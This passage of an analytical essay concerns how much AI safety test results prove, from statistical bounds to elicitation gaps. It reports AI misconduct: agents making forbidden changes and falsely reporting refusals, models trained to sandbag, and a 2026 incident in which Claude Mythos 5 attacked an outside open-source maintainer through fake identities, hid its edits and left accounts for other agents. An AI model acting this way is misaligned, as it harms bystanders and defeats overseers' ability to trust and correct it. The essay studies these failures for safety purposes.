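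All of this concerns how often a model fails, not whether it can fail at all. One reproduced failure is close to conclusive evidence that it can, but a clean record is almost no evidence that it can't if the failure is rare. The 2024 paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* makes this point about capability, saying that a successful test sets a lower bound because the system can do at least that much. Developers then know that their protections must go beyond the bound, but not how far. The rule of three does provide an upper limit, but only on the rate of success in attempts like the ones the testers made.

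A clean record from one mix of prompts places no limit on the harm rate under another mix, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared two common benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from users of a chatbot site, and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is only limited evidence against the benchmarks, because the queries came from ordinary use and the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check how well they do.

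The attempts may also not be fully independent. Suppose the company's 60 e-mails were 15 versions each of four basic tricks. If results within each group have a correlation of only 0.1, a standard correction reduces the 60 attempts to the equivalent of about 25, and the upper limit on the leak rate rises from 5 to roughly 12 percent. The real correlation may be much stronger, since rewording rarely stopped a working attack in *The Framing Gap*. If all 15 versions of a trick succeed or fail together, the company has effectively made only four attempts, and the limit is 53 percent.

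Published results often leave out what readers would need to make such corrections. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that cause trouble, but not the share of responses that are bad, which is what matters to users.

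### Testing the test

Counting attempts does not work for skilled attackers. If someone sends a hundred e-mails and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts this as one trial. A second trial would need a different attacker who starts from scratch. The rule of three gives no useful bound after one trial, so the likelihood ratio has to be estimated another way.

How much a failed attempt proves depends on how often the attackers would succeed against a dangerous system and how often they would appear to succeed against a safe one. Evaluators usually publish only an attack success rate, which can make a useless test look impressive. Suppose a company counted every message that quoted an internal document as a leak, even a reply giving the office's opening hours, and the attackers "succeeded" against 90 percent of both flawed and sound agents. Flawed and sound agents would then be equally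 likely to pass, so the likelihood ratio for a pass would be 1.

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety if attackers succeed about as often against safe systems as against dangerous ones. If they succeed against 90 percent of dangerous systems and 85 percent of safe ones, five independent failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failed campaign with rates of 90 and 10 percent. Matching that one campaign with a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts, none producing harm, if the test is meant to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. Spending on better attackers and a stricter definition of a leak may therefore achieve more than spending on a longer list.

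To find out how often a test catches a dangerous system, testers need to try it on a reference model, a system that already has the dangerous ability or flaw. The company could prepare ten copies of the mail agent with known weaknesses, mix them with other copies, and ask the attackers to find out which ones leak. If the attackers caught none of the planted weaknesses, their failure to find one in the real agent would be no evidence that it doesn't leak. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them, and that without this figure readers cannot judge how much a null result proves.

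Ten copies would give only a rough figure. If the attackers caught nine, the estimate would be 90 percent, but a true rate as low as about 55 percent would also fit that result. At 55 percent, with the same false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio is about 1/2 instead of 1/9, and the chance that the real agent is flawed is about 17 percent instead of 4.5. The planted weaknesses also have to resemble the ones an attacker would find. If the real agent can recognise a test and behave differently in it, the rate measured on the copies will be too high.

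The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because it requires systems known to be safe. Testers who can't measure it can assume the highest value they consider plausible. This is the cautious choice, because a higher false-alarm rate makes a clean result less reassuring.

### Claims that an ability is absent

A developer that says a model cannot help with some dangerous task is making a claim about how often the model succeeds, even if it gives no number. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposed a formal test for such claims. The developer first chooses a threshold, such as succeeding in 1 percent of attempts. It then assumes that the model's success rate is at or above that threshold, and rejects the assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the results would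 be very surprising if the assumption were true. With too little data, the assumption stands, so a developer can no longer show that a capability is absent just by running a small test.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the policy claims attached to them. A test is underpowered when it has too few trials to be likely to confirm a claim that is true. If the threshold is a 1 percent success rate, 299 attempts without a success are enough to rule out a higher rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level. But a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the threshold, has only a 74 percent chance of producing no successes in 299 attempts. Developers who want a safe model to have a good chance of passing need more attempts and a rule that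 allows a few successes.

Testing for several dangerous abilities at once requires even more attempts. If a developer tests 20 abilities and accepts a 5 percent risk of error on each, it can expect to clear one dangerous ability by mistake if all 20 are right at the threshold. The simplest remedy, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include, is to divide the permitted error by the number of abilities. With 20 abilities, each would need about twice as many clean attempts. The paper also describes a method in which testers recalculate the evidence after every attempt and stop as soon as it is strong enough. This takes up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average when the ability is absent.

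The number of attempts matters especially for agents, because the same agent may do a task properly one time and cause damage the next. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured this in 2,128 runs with nine models. The agents worked on 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems. A program restored the database before each run and compared it with its starting state afterwards to find harmful changes that the task did not permit. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop because a change to the company's systems needed a review board's approval.

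Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of its 32 runs on that task, or 16 percent, and on none of the other 19 tasks. At that rate, an auditor who ran the task once would have had an 84 percent chance of missing the problem. The chance of missing it would still have been slightly above half after four runs, and would have fallen below 5 percent only after 18. With only 32 runs in the study, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 5.3 percent, and the auditor would then need about 55 runs.

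No model did damage in every run of any task, so auditors could not have drawn up a list of tasks that always go wrong. Khurdi concludes that audits before launch cannot certify an agent of this kind, and that something has to check each run just before the agent makes a change. The numbers support this only for audits with a single run, since anyone who can simulate an office task once can probably do so 55 times. Audits become impractical when damage is much rarer than it was in these runs. Khurdi also built the tasks so that damage would happen some of the time, and classed the Opus runs as exploratory before they began, so the 16 percent figure is weak evidence of how often the model does damage in real offices.

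The study also found that tests can produce false null results. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change but reported that it had refused. Anyone who graded those runs by reading the agent's messages would have recorded 12 safe refusals. The simulated company's own checks did little better. They passed 18 of the 20 runs in which three other models did damage on this task, because the checks looked only at the fields that the task mentioned. A scorer that overlooks damage makes a clean result almost as likely for a dangerous agent as for a safe one, and repeating the test does not help.

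### What aircraft engineers did when testing ran out

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem in the early 1990s, with much stricter requirements. Some flight software had to have at most a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out for NASA how long it would take to test for that failure rate. Software that just met the requirement would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average. Testers could expect to wait more than a million years for a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

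A Bayesian calculation gives the same result. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failing, they would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this. One was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Another was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs.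 But people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing cannot establish that versions fail independently, because versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably not do so in a century of testing.

The one exception was software that receives very few inputs in real use, because testers can run many years' worth of them quickly. If the software handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would take 16 days. Testing can't be sped up this way for a flight control system, which handles ten or more inputs a second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one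 meaningful case, though probably not in all.

For the rest, Butler and Finelli saw two unattractive options: accept less demanding requirements, or give up on establishing reliability by experiment. Engineers choosing between methods of making software extremely reliable would have to rely on "extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning", which means arguing from how the system was built.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their 1993 paper, which had reached much the same conclusion, and on what engineers had done since. The aviation standard DO-178B required developers to follow good practice but not to prove a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini had objected that this meant demanding extreme reliability while accepting a method that could not establish it. Some practitioners concluded instead from the same argument that the standard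 was right not to require proof of the number, since nobody could provide it. Two decades later there was still little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices helped. Strigini was still working on the problem in 2025, when *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* described expensive analyses in support of very low accident rates as "so often wrong".

A second response was to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability also had to have separate safety mechanisms. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also questioned whether the software itself had to meet such extreme targets. The pressure has nevertheless been toward stricter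 targets. By 2011, according to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the failure rate allowed at an earlier plant.

Faster computers let engineers run much longer tests of software in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the simulator, or the program that checks each answer, may then be wrong. They never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can establish, since this depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can do.

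They also came to put more weight on the probability that a system has no faults of the relevant kind. Good design and mathematical proof are evidence for that, rather than for any particular failure rate. Suppose the company using the mail agent expects 10,000 hostile e-mails a year and would tolerate one leak in ten years, a rate of 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, it would need 300,000 attempts without a leak. At ten seconds each, a computer could run them in about five weeks, but they would all have to be different attacks and resemble whatever thieves try next year. If the company instead removes every tool that can carry data out, an inspector can check the settings in an afternoon, and the remaining doubt is whether there is a route the inspector didn't know about.

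## Why a capable system may not show what it can do

The company could run all 300,000 attempts on its mail agent, find no leak and still be wrong to conclude that the agent is safe. The testers may have drawn out less of what the agent can do than a determined thief would. The model may have behaved well because something in the messages revealed that they were a test. Or the company may switch to a newer model in March and connect the payroll system, so that it is no longer using the agent it tested. More attempts of the same kind would not fix any of these problems.

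### What a better test brings out

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a system did in a test and what it could do with better elicitation. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because that would take a perfect test, but researchers can measure how much more a better test brings out than a worse one.

The easiest improvement is to let the model work for longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built simulated company networks for models to break into. One, called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. In tests in early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 16 with 100 million. The larger budget required more money but no more skill. UK AISI found that models were still making progress at the highest budgets it tried, so 16 steps is not the limit. According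 to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, raising the token caps that evaluators usually set also changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

Since 2024, OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models, have described test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out behaviour that the testers didn't see. Claiming that a model can do no more than it did in the test therefore requires a further argument.

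That argument is harder to make if the model may be sandbagging. In 2025 UK AISI tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging in a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform, and the other team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a model on a single correct example of the task consistently restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is less of a problem for a developer who wants to know what a model can do, because they need the score after this training, whatever the reason for the earlier one.

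The game built on experiments from 2024. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. Training was less dependable when the researchers could only grade the model's answers and had no good ones to show it. Developers will be in the same position if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of its teachers.

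### When a test sets an upper limit

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Joshua Clymer, explains what the further argument requires. A developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a coding model plants in the company's software each month. The developer then builds a test task that resembles the harmful one, gets the best performance it can on it, and extrapolates to real use. The result is an upper limit on the harm only if whoever performs the test task is at least as dangerous as whoever will act in real use.

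When the danger is a person misusing the model, a team of testers stands in for that person. Whether the test shows the most a misuser could do depends on how the testers' labour and skill compare with the misuser's. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber and outclass the lone terrorists who might try the same thing, but they do not outclass everyone who would experiment with a model whose weights anyone can download.

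In other cases, the worry is that something in real use may cause the model itself to behave in ways it never did in the test. The developer then needs a stand-in for the model, a version that performs at least as dangerously in the test as the real one might after launch. Clymer considers two ways to get one.

The easier way is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with any request. The developer must first list the reasons it might still underperform, including sandbagging, a lingering reluctance to do harm, and a habit of imitating people on tasks where a less human method would work better. The developer must then show that the helpfulness training removed most of them. A general reluctance to do harm would show up in training that included some dangerous tasks, so the training would probably remove it. Sandbagging confined to a few important tests might survive,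 so the developer needs separate reasons to think it unlikely.

Clymer offers three such grounds. One is that models seemed barely able to reason that they ought to hide an ability. That ground is much weaker now than when he wrote, because several models in 2026 often remark that they may be in a test. The other two are that the model's scores fit the trend set by earlier models, and that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as expected. Underperformance on a few tasks tends to stand out, and engineers trying to improve the model will tend to train out underperformance on many. This argument is good for familiar skills such as programming but weak for abilities whose normal level nobody knows.

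The more expensive way is to train the model on the dangerous task and then test it on similar tasks. The developer has to argue that a model that holds back in the test would also hold back in training, that training penalises holding back, and that the penalty stops it. Each step can fail. In Clymer's example of ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, a model that holds back on only one of the test tasks would never have been penalised for it. Human graders may be unable to tell a mediocre answer from the best the model could give. A developer who can afford only a handful of demonstrations may not have enough to change the model's behaviour.

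Clymer still expects such training to work fairly quickly in many cases, because "do not hold back" is a simple lesson. The password experiments support this, but researchers had built the underperformance into those models, and underperformance that arose by itself might be harder to remove. He also points out that the training doesn't have to recover all of a model's ability, as long as the developer leaves a margin for what the training missed.

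### The incident of July 2026

Mistaken assumptions about behaviour can mislead testers as badly as mistaken assumptions about ability. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test from late July 2026 that compared two simulated networks. The institute ran seven models 122 times on a task that required them to break in and find a protected piece of data. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems. The institute had deliberately given them open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. It wanted to see the most the models could do. Nobody had built live monitoring for the runs.

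In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions. Two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, apparently to reach the data it was supposed to find. It created several false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One agent left instructions and accounts for others working on the same task, and later agents used them. The maintainer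 refused the code. General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The agents didn't break out of their virtual machines. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, but the institute hadn't forbidden it either, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need that instruction. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. That doesn't fully explain the agents' conduct, because they did the same in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

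Someone reasoning from the agents' access and ability would have flagged this arrangement in advance, because it combined skilled hacking agents, an open connection, disabled filters and no live monitoring. They would also have flagged the institute's earlier tests, in which nobody had noticed anything of the kind. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It is now searching its old records for similar behaviour it may have missed.

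### Replaying the incident

In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why this had happened. The researchers took the record of the incident up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, condensed it into the kind of summary that long-running agents use as memory, and let models continue from there. A simulator without internet access responded to the models' actions, so nothing they did affected anyone.

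During the incident, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. The researchers therefore added up to 16 statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. With all 16 statements included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

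The researchers also questioned the model directly. With about four of the added statements included, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked when it resumed work. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for three of them the gap largely disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Interviewing Mythos 5 about its scruples would therefore have reassured the interviewer while revealing little about how it would act.

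Results can also depend on where testers start a task. In other 2026 tests, UK AISI found no model that sabotaged safety research unprompted. But when it placed models partway through a sabotage attempt, Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad inferences. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not human, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that rewarding finished tasks in training encouraged it, but they say their evidence for this is indirect.

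To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios. In each, a model worked on a simulated security challenge with a stated target and could also attack someone else. The results varied greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason the model gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
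| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two zeros at the bottom, GPT-5.5's deserves less trust than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack if given an easier opportunity, and a more skilful successor might attack too. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because, in 153 of its 200 runs, the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the run was due to end.

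### Better behaviour or better recognition

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, attacked far less than Mythos 5 did. They also showed much more evaluation awareness, meaning they more often suspected that they were in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. The drop in attacks may therefore not be entirely due to progress in training.

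The newer models attack less in the simulations and more often mention that they might be in a test. Anthropic's training may have made them better behaved, and they might recognise tests more often simply because they are more capable. Alternatively, the training may have left their tendencies unchanged, and they behave well only when they suspect a test. Both explanations predict the same results, so the results barely change the odds between them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say that they cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause.

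The size of the drop rules out some versions of the second explanation. Suppose Opus 5.5 had kept the tendencies of Mythos 5, so that it attacked in 60 percent of the runs it believed were genuine and never when it suspected a test. It would have to suspect a test in about 98 percent of runs to have even a one in twenty chance of completing all 300 without an attack. If the three runs of each scenario always turn out alike, only 100 of the runs are independent, and the figure is 95 percent. So if Opus 5.5 recognised only half of the scenarios as tests, most of the improvement would have to be real.

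Researchers can't easily measure how often a model recognises a test. The model may recognise one without writing anything about it, and asking about the purpose of the exercise may itself make the model suspicious. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test on its own in 2 percent of cases, but identified one in 45 percent when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for.

An experiment that varied only the signs that a scenario is a test would be more informative. If adding obvious signs made Mythos 5 stop attacking, and removing them made Opus 5.5 start, then the models' recognition of the test would better explain the difference in their behavior. If Opus 5.5 behaved equally well however convincing the scenario was, its training would explain its good behavior. Developers with access to their models' internals could also weaken whatever internal signal accompanies suspicion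 of a test and check whether the behavior changes.

Records of real use would also help, since that is the conduct people care about. But they would take a long time to gather, and someone would have to watch closely enough to notice an attack. The most natural comparison would be to repeat the July evaluation with the newer models, but the institute can hardly give them open internet access again. It is building finer network controls that should keep some of the realism.

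Recognition can also lead testers to overestimate the danger. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack because it sees nobody to harm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported, from pre-release tests, that the model attacked more often than its predecessors. Its 32 percent attack rate may be higher than it would be on the real internet, although the attacks also broke the rules of the simulated task.

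### Null results that expired within months

Even a perfect test describes only the system tested. UK AISI's simulated networks show how quickly test results can go out of date.

Until April 2026, no model had taken over The Last Ones, a network that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours to complete. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. A second network, "Cooling Tower", remained unsolved.

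About a month after that null result, in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3, though with so few attempts the improvement could be luck. The product name had not changed, so a company that relied on the April result might not have realised that it needed a newer result.

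OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the networks, according to UK AISI, so the progress was not confined to one developer. Opus 4.6's failures are still good evidence about Opus 4.6, but once Mythos Preview arrived, they no longer indicated what the best models could do to such a network.

The number of successes also gave little warning, because ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 percent. The average number of steps completed was more informative, since Opus 4.6 had already completed half the steps on average without ever finishing. Testers who record partial progress can sometimes see that a null result will soon no longer hold.

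Clymer proposes treating a changing system as a series of fixed ones. The developer tests under conditions slightly more favourable to the attacker than today's, and tests again as tools and training methods improve. This works only while the model stays on the developer's own servers, because once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict or withdraw the model if a later test shows that the danger has grown.

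Companies have not committed very firmly to this kind of upkeep. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under their standard, a company should keep checking its protections after launch, since better supporting software can create new threats even if the model stays the same. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17 percent. The scores measure written promises, and some companies may do more in practice.

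### Can anything count against a hidden ability?

A developer who has provided good testers, large budgets and special training may find this unfair. If a bad result proves danger and a good one proves only that the danger is hidden, no test could ever favour the developer, and the same reasoning could be used to argue that a pocket calculator is dangerous.

The complaint seems to fit the treatment of the simulated attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting an attack as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation, yet they don't give full credit to a model that behaves well and says it is in a test. One reason to count such attacks is that models can treat real situations as simulated. In July, Mythos 5 said the maintainer wasn't real, which was false, and OpenAI has found that models reasoned they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic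 from real use. The researchers also make allowances in the developers' favour. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognised the simulation so often that they didn't trust the results.

The complaint has a better answer when it concerns abilities, because the claim that a model is hiding one makes predictions that can fail. If a model is holding back on a task, training it on good examples should produce a sudden improvement, as it did in the password experiments. If it doesn't improve, the claim becomes less likely. The model might also be resisting the training, but developers can check how plausible that is by building reference models with a hidden ability and seeing how often the same training exposes it. If the training recovers the ability in nearly all of a varied set of these models, it is hard to attribute the original model's lack of improvement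 to resistance.

Smooth trends across models can also help show whether a model is hiding an ability. A model that began to hide its hacking ability would probably score below the trend set by its predecessors, and it would have difficulty underperforming by just the right amount on every related task. This method works only if the trend was reasonably steady beforehand. Some abilities improve in jumps, so an unexpected score on those is little evidence that the model is hiding anything.

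It also helps to ask how much capability the tests would have to be missing. Suppose a model completes 4 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones after a serious attempt at elicitation. A tenfold larger budget improved Opus 4.6's score by about 60 percent, and the same improvement would take this model to 6 or 7 steps. Anyone who says it could complete all 32 is claiming an eightfold gap and should explain what would cause it. The comparison is rough, since later steps may be harder than earlier ones and a gap measured on one model may not apply to another, but it gives an estimate that further tests can support or contradict. A developer can then add a safety margin based on the gaps testers have found.

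These methods work much less well for propensities. Training Opus 5.5 to attack outsiders would show that it can learn to, which nobody doubts, but not how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Evidence about that has to come from scenarios the model believes are real and from monitored use. Both are still scarce, so doubts about Opus 5.5 are reasonable for now. If it kept behaving well through many convincing scenarios and a long period of close monitoring, it would be unreasonable for those doubts not to weaken at all.

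No one doubted that the mail agent could send files, so the head of security does not need to argue that it has hidden abilities. But the sales director can fairly ask which test result would be good enough for a launch, and the head of security should answer before the next test begins. A reasonable standard might be that the attackers must find at least nine of ten planted weaknesses and fail against the real agent, and that the company will repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

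## How reliable are arguments made without a demonstration?

The head of security can name a test result that would settle the argument about the mail agent. Critics of AI safety research complain that the field's best-known arguments come with no such test. If the critics are right, an argument for danger may remain unrefuted after every failed test only because no test could count against it.

### The charge that the theory cannot be tested

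*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the dispute, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and were responding to people who say its work will destroy the world. The book argues that training AI with anything like present methods would produce systems with preferences very unlike ours, and that once these systems were more powerful than people, they would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

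The critics found that the chapter meant to show why this is likely contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and almost no research on real models. They want a theory of what training does to a model, with predictions that researchers can check on existing models. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence.

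Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence in an online appendix, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human, so it fits a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. They object more strongly that Yudkowsky and Soares discount a model's friendliness because developers trained it to seem friendly. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the cookies, but nobody takes the poison theory seriously without specific evidence.

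This complaint is partly right, for the same reason that a week without a leak counts slightly in the mail agent's favour. Anyone who cites the blackmail as evidence of dangerous drives must also count the huge number of conversations without anything of the sort as evidence against them. That evidence may be weak, because a chat about recipes gives a model with dangerous drives little occasion to show them. The cookie comparison is also imperfect, because nobody has spent months training the colleague to hand out cookies whatever the motive. And "human drives" can also be stretched to fit almost any behaviour, since people have done nearly every bad thing that a model might do.

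Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's comparison of training to evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have expected evolution to produce a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can act only on the genome, which doesn't record what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think training is more like an upbringing, whose effects can be predicted. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

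They also reject the book's claim that developers will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. There is a wide range between a powerless system and one that could conquer the world, and Microsoft, for example, is somewhere in the middle. Developers can find and fix problems along the way, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This argument is reasonable, but it also lacks a demonstration for the systems in question, because it assumes that the problems will show up while people can still fix them.

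According to the essay, the most plausible future risks have direct precedents, such as flattery and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task), in existing systems. That is less comforting now than it was in November 2025, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so mostly to get a better score.

### Where the probabilities come from

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar criticism of numerical estimates of AI risk, such as a 10 percent chance of extinction, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can count past accidents and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but people estimating the chance of extinction by AI have no past cases to count and no theory precise enough to calculate it. Their estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan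 and Kapoor consider too weak a basis for policy.

Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post, criticises what it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone concedes that a catastrophe is far from established, gives it a 1 percent chance, and points out that 1 percent of an enormous loss is still enormous. The person offers no new evidence for the 1 percent, even though the conclusion sounds modest. The post asks for extensive argument before anyone assigns such a probability to a claim that seemed implausible to begin with.

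*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough figures by citing the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When people must make a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements.

This seems right as far as it goes, but Roger Boisjoly and the other engineers were worried about specific rubber seals in the booster rockets, not about rockets in general. They had seen damage to those seals after earlier flights, and they knew that the launch morning would be unusually cold.

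The same paper also answers an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, someone could forbid almost anything by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. The paper replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. They are, but Narayanan and Kapoor distrust those figures, so the reply will not persuade anyone who shares their doubts.

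### Whether present systems are evidence about future ones

When asked for evidence from existing models, defenders of the general argument reply that these are the wrong systems to study. They say the worry was always about systems that pursue goals as people do, by privately working out what each action would lead to and choosing accordingly. Humans are the one known example. They outwit each other, and groups have tried to exterminate each other over fairly small differences in values. On this view, finding no sign of private scheming in a language model doesn't refute the worry, because a language model isn't that kind of system.

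If language models are safe because they can't plot, the same limitation makes them less useful, and developers are trying to remove it. An engineer might correctly conclude that today's models are harmless, later make a small change that removes the limitation, and still rely on the old conclusion.

One objection is that this divides AI too sharply into two classes. Models as useful as today's might have turned out to need goals of their own, like a chimpanzee that does nothing without a treat. Instead they mostly follow instructions. This is evidence for anyone who was unsure beforehand, even if it doesn't settle how a more capable system would behave. Another objection is that the human example can support the opposite conclusion, since most people care about others and don't try to destroy the world. Applying either conclusion to AI requires showing that the same mechanism is at work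 in humans and AI.

Some who accept the general argument add that their theory predicted roughly the good behaviour seen in chatbots so far. If rival theories predicted it equally well, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so the behaviour neither counts against their theory nor supports it over its rivals.

The sharp division also looks less convincing than it once did, because current models now plan well enough to provide some evidence about systems that plan. In one of the 2026 incidents described below, a model was trying to get an account on a website. It worked out that it needed an e-mail address for the account, a phone number for the address and money for the number, and it tried to get each of them. It did much of this planning in text that people could read afterwards, so the planning was hardly secret.

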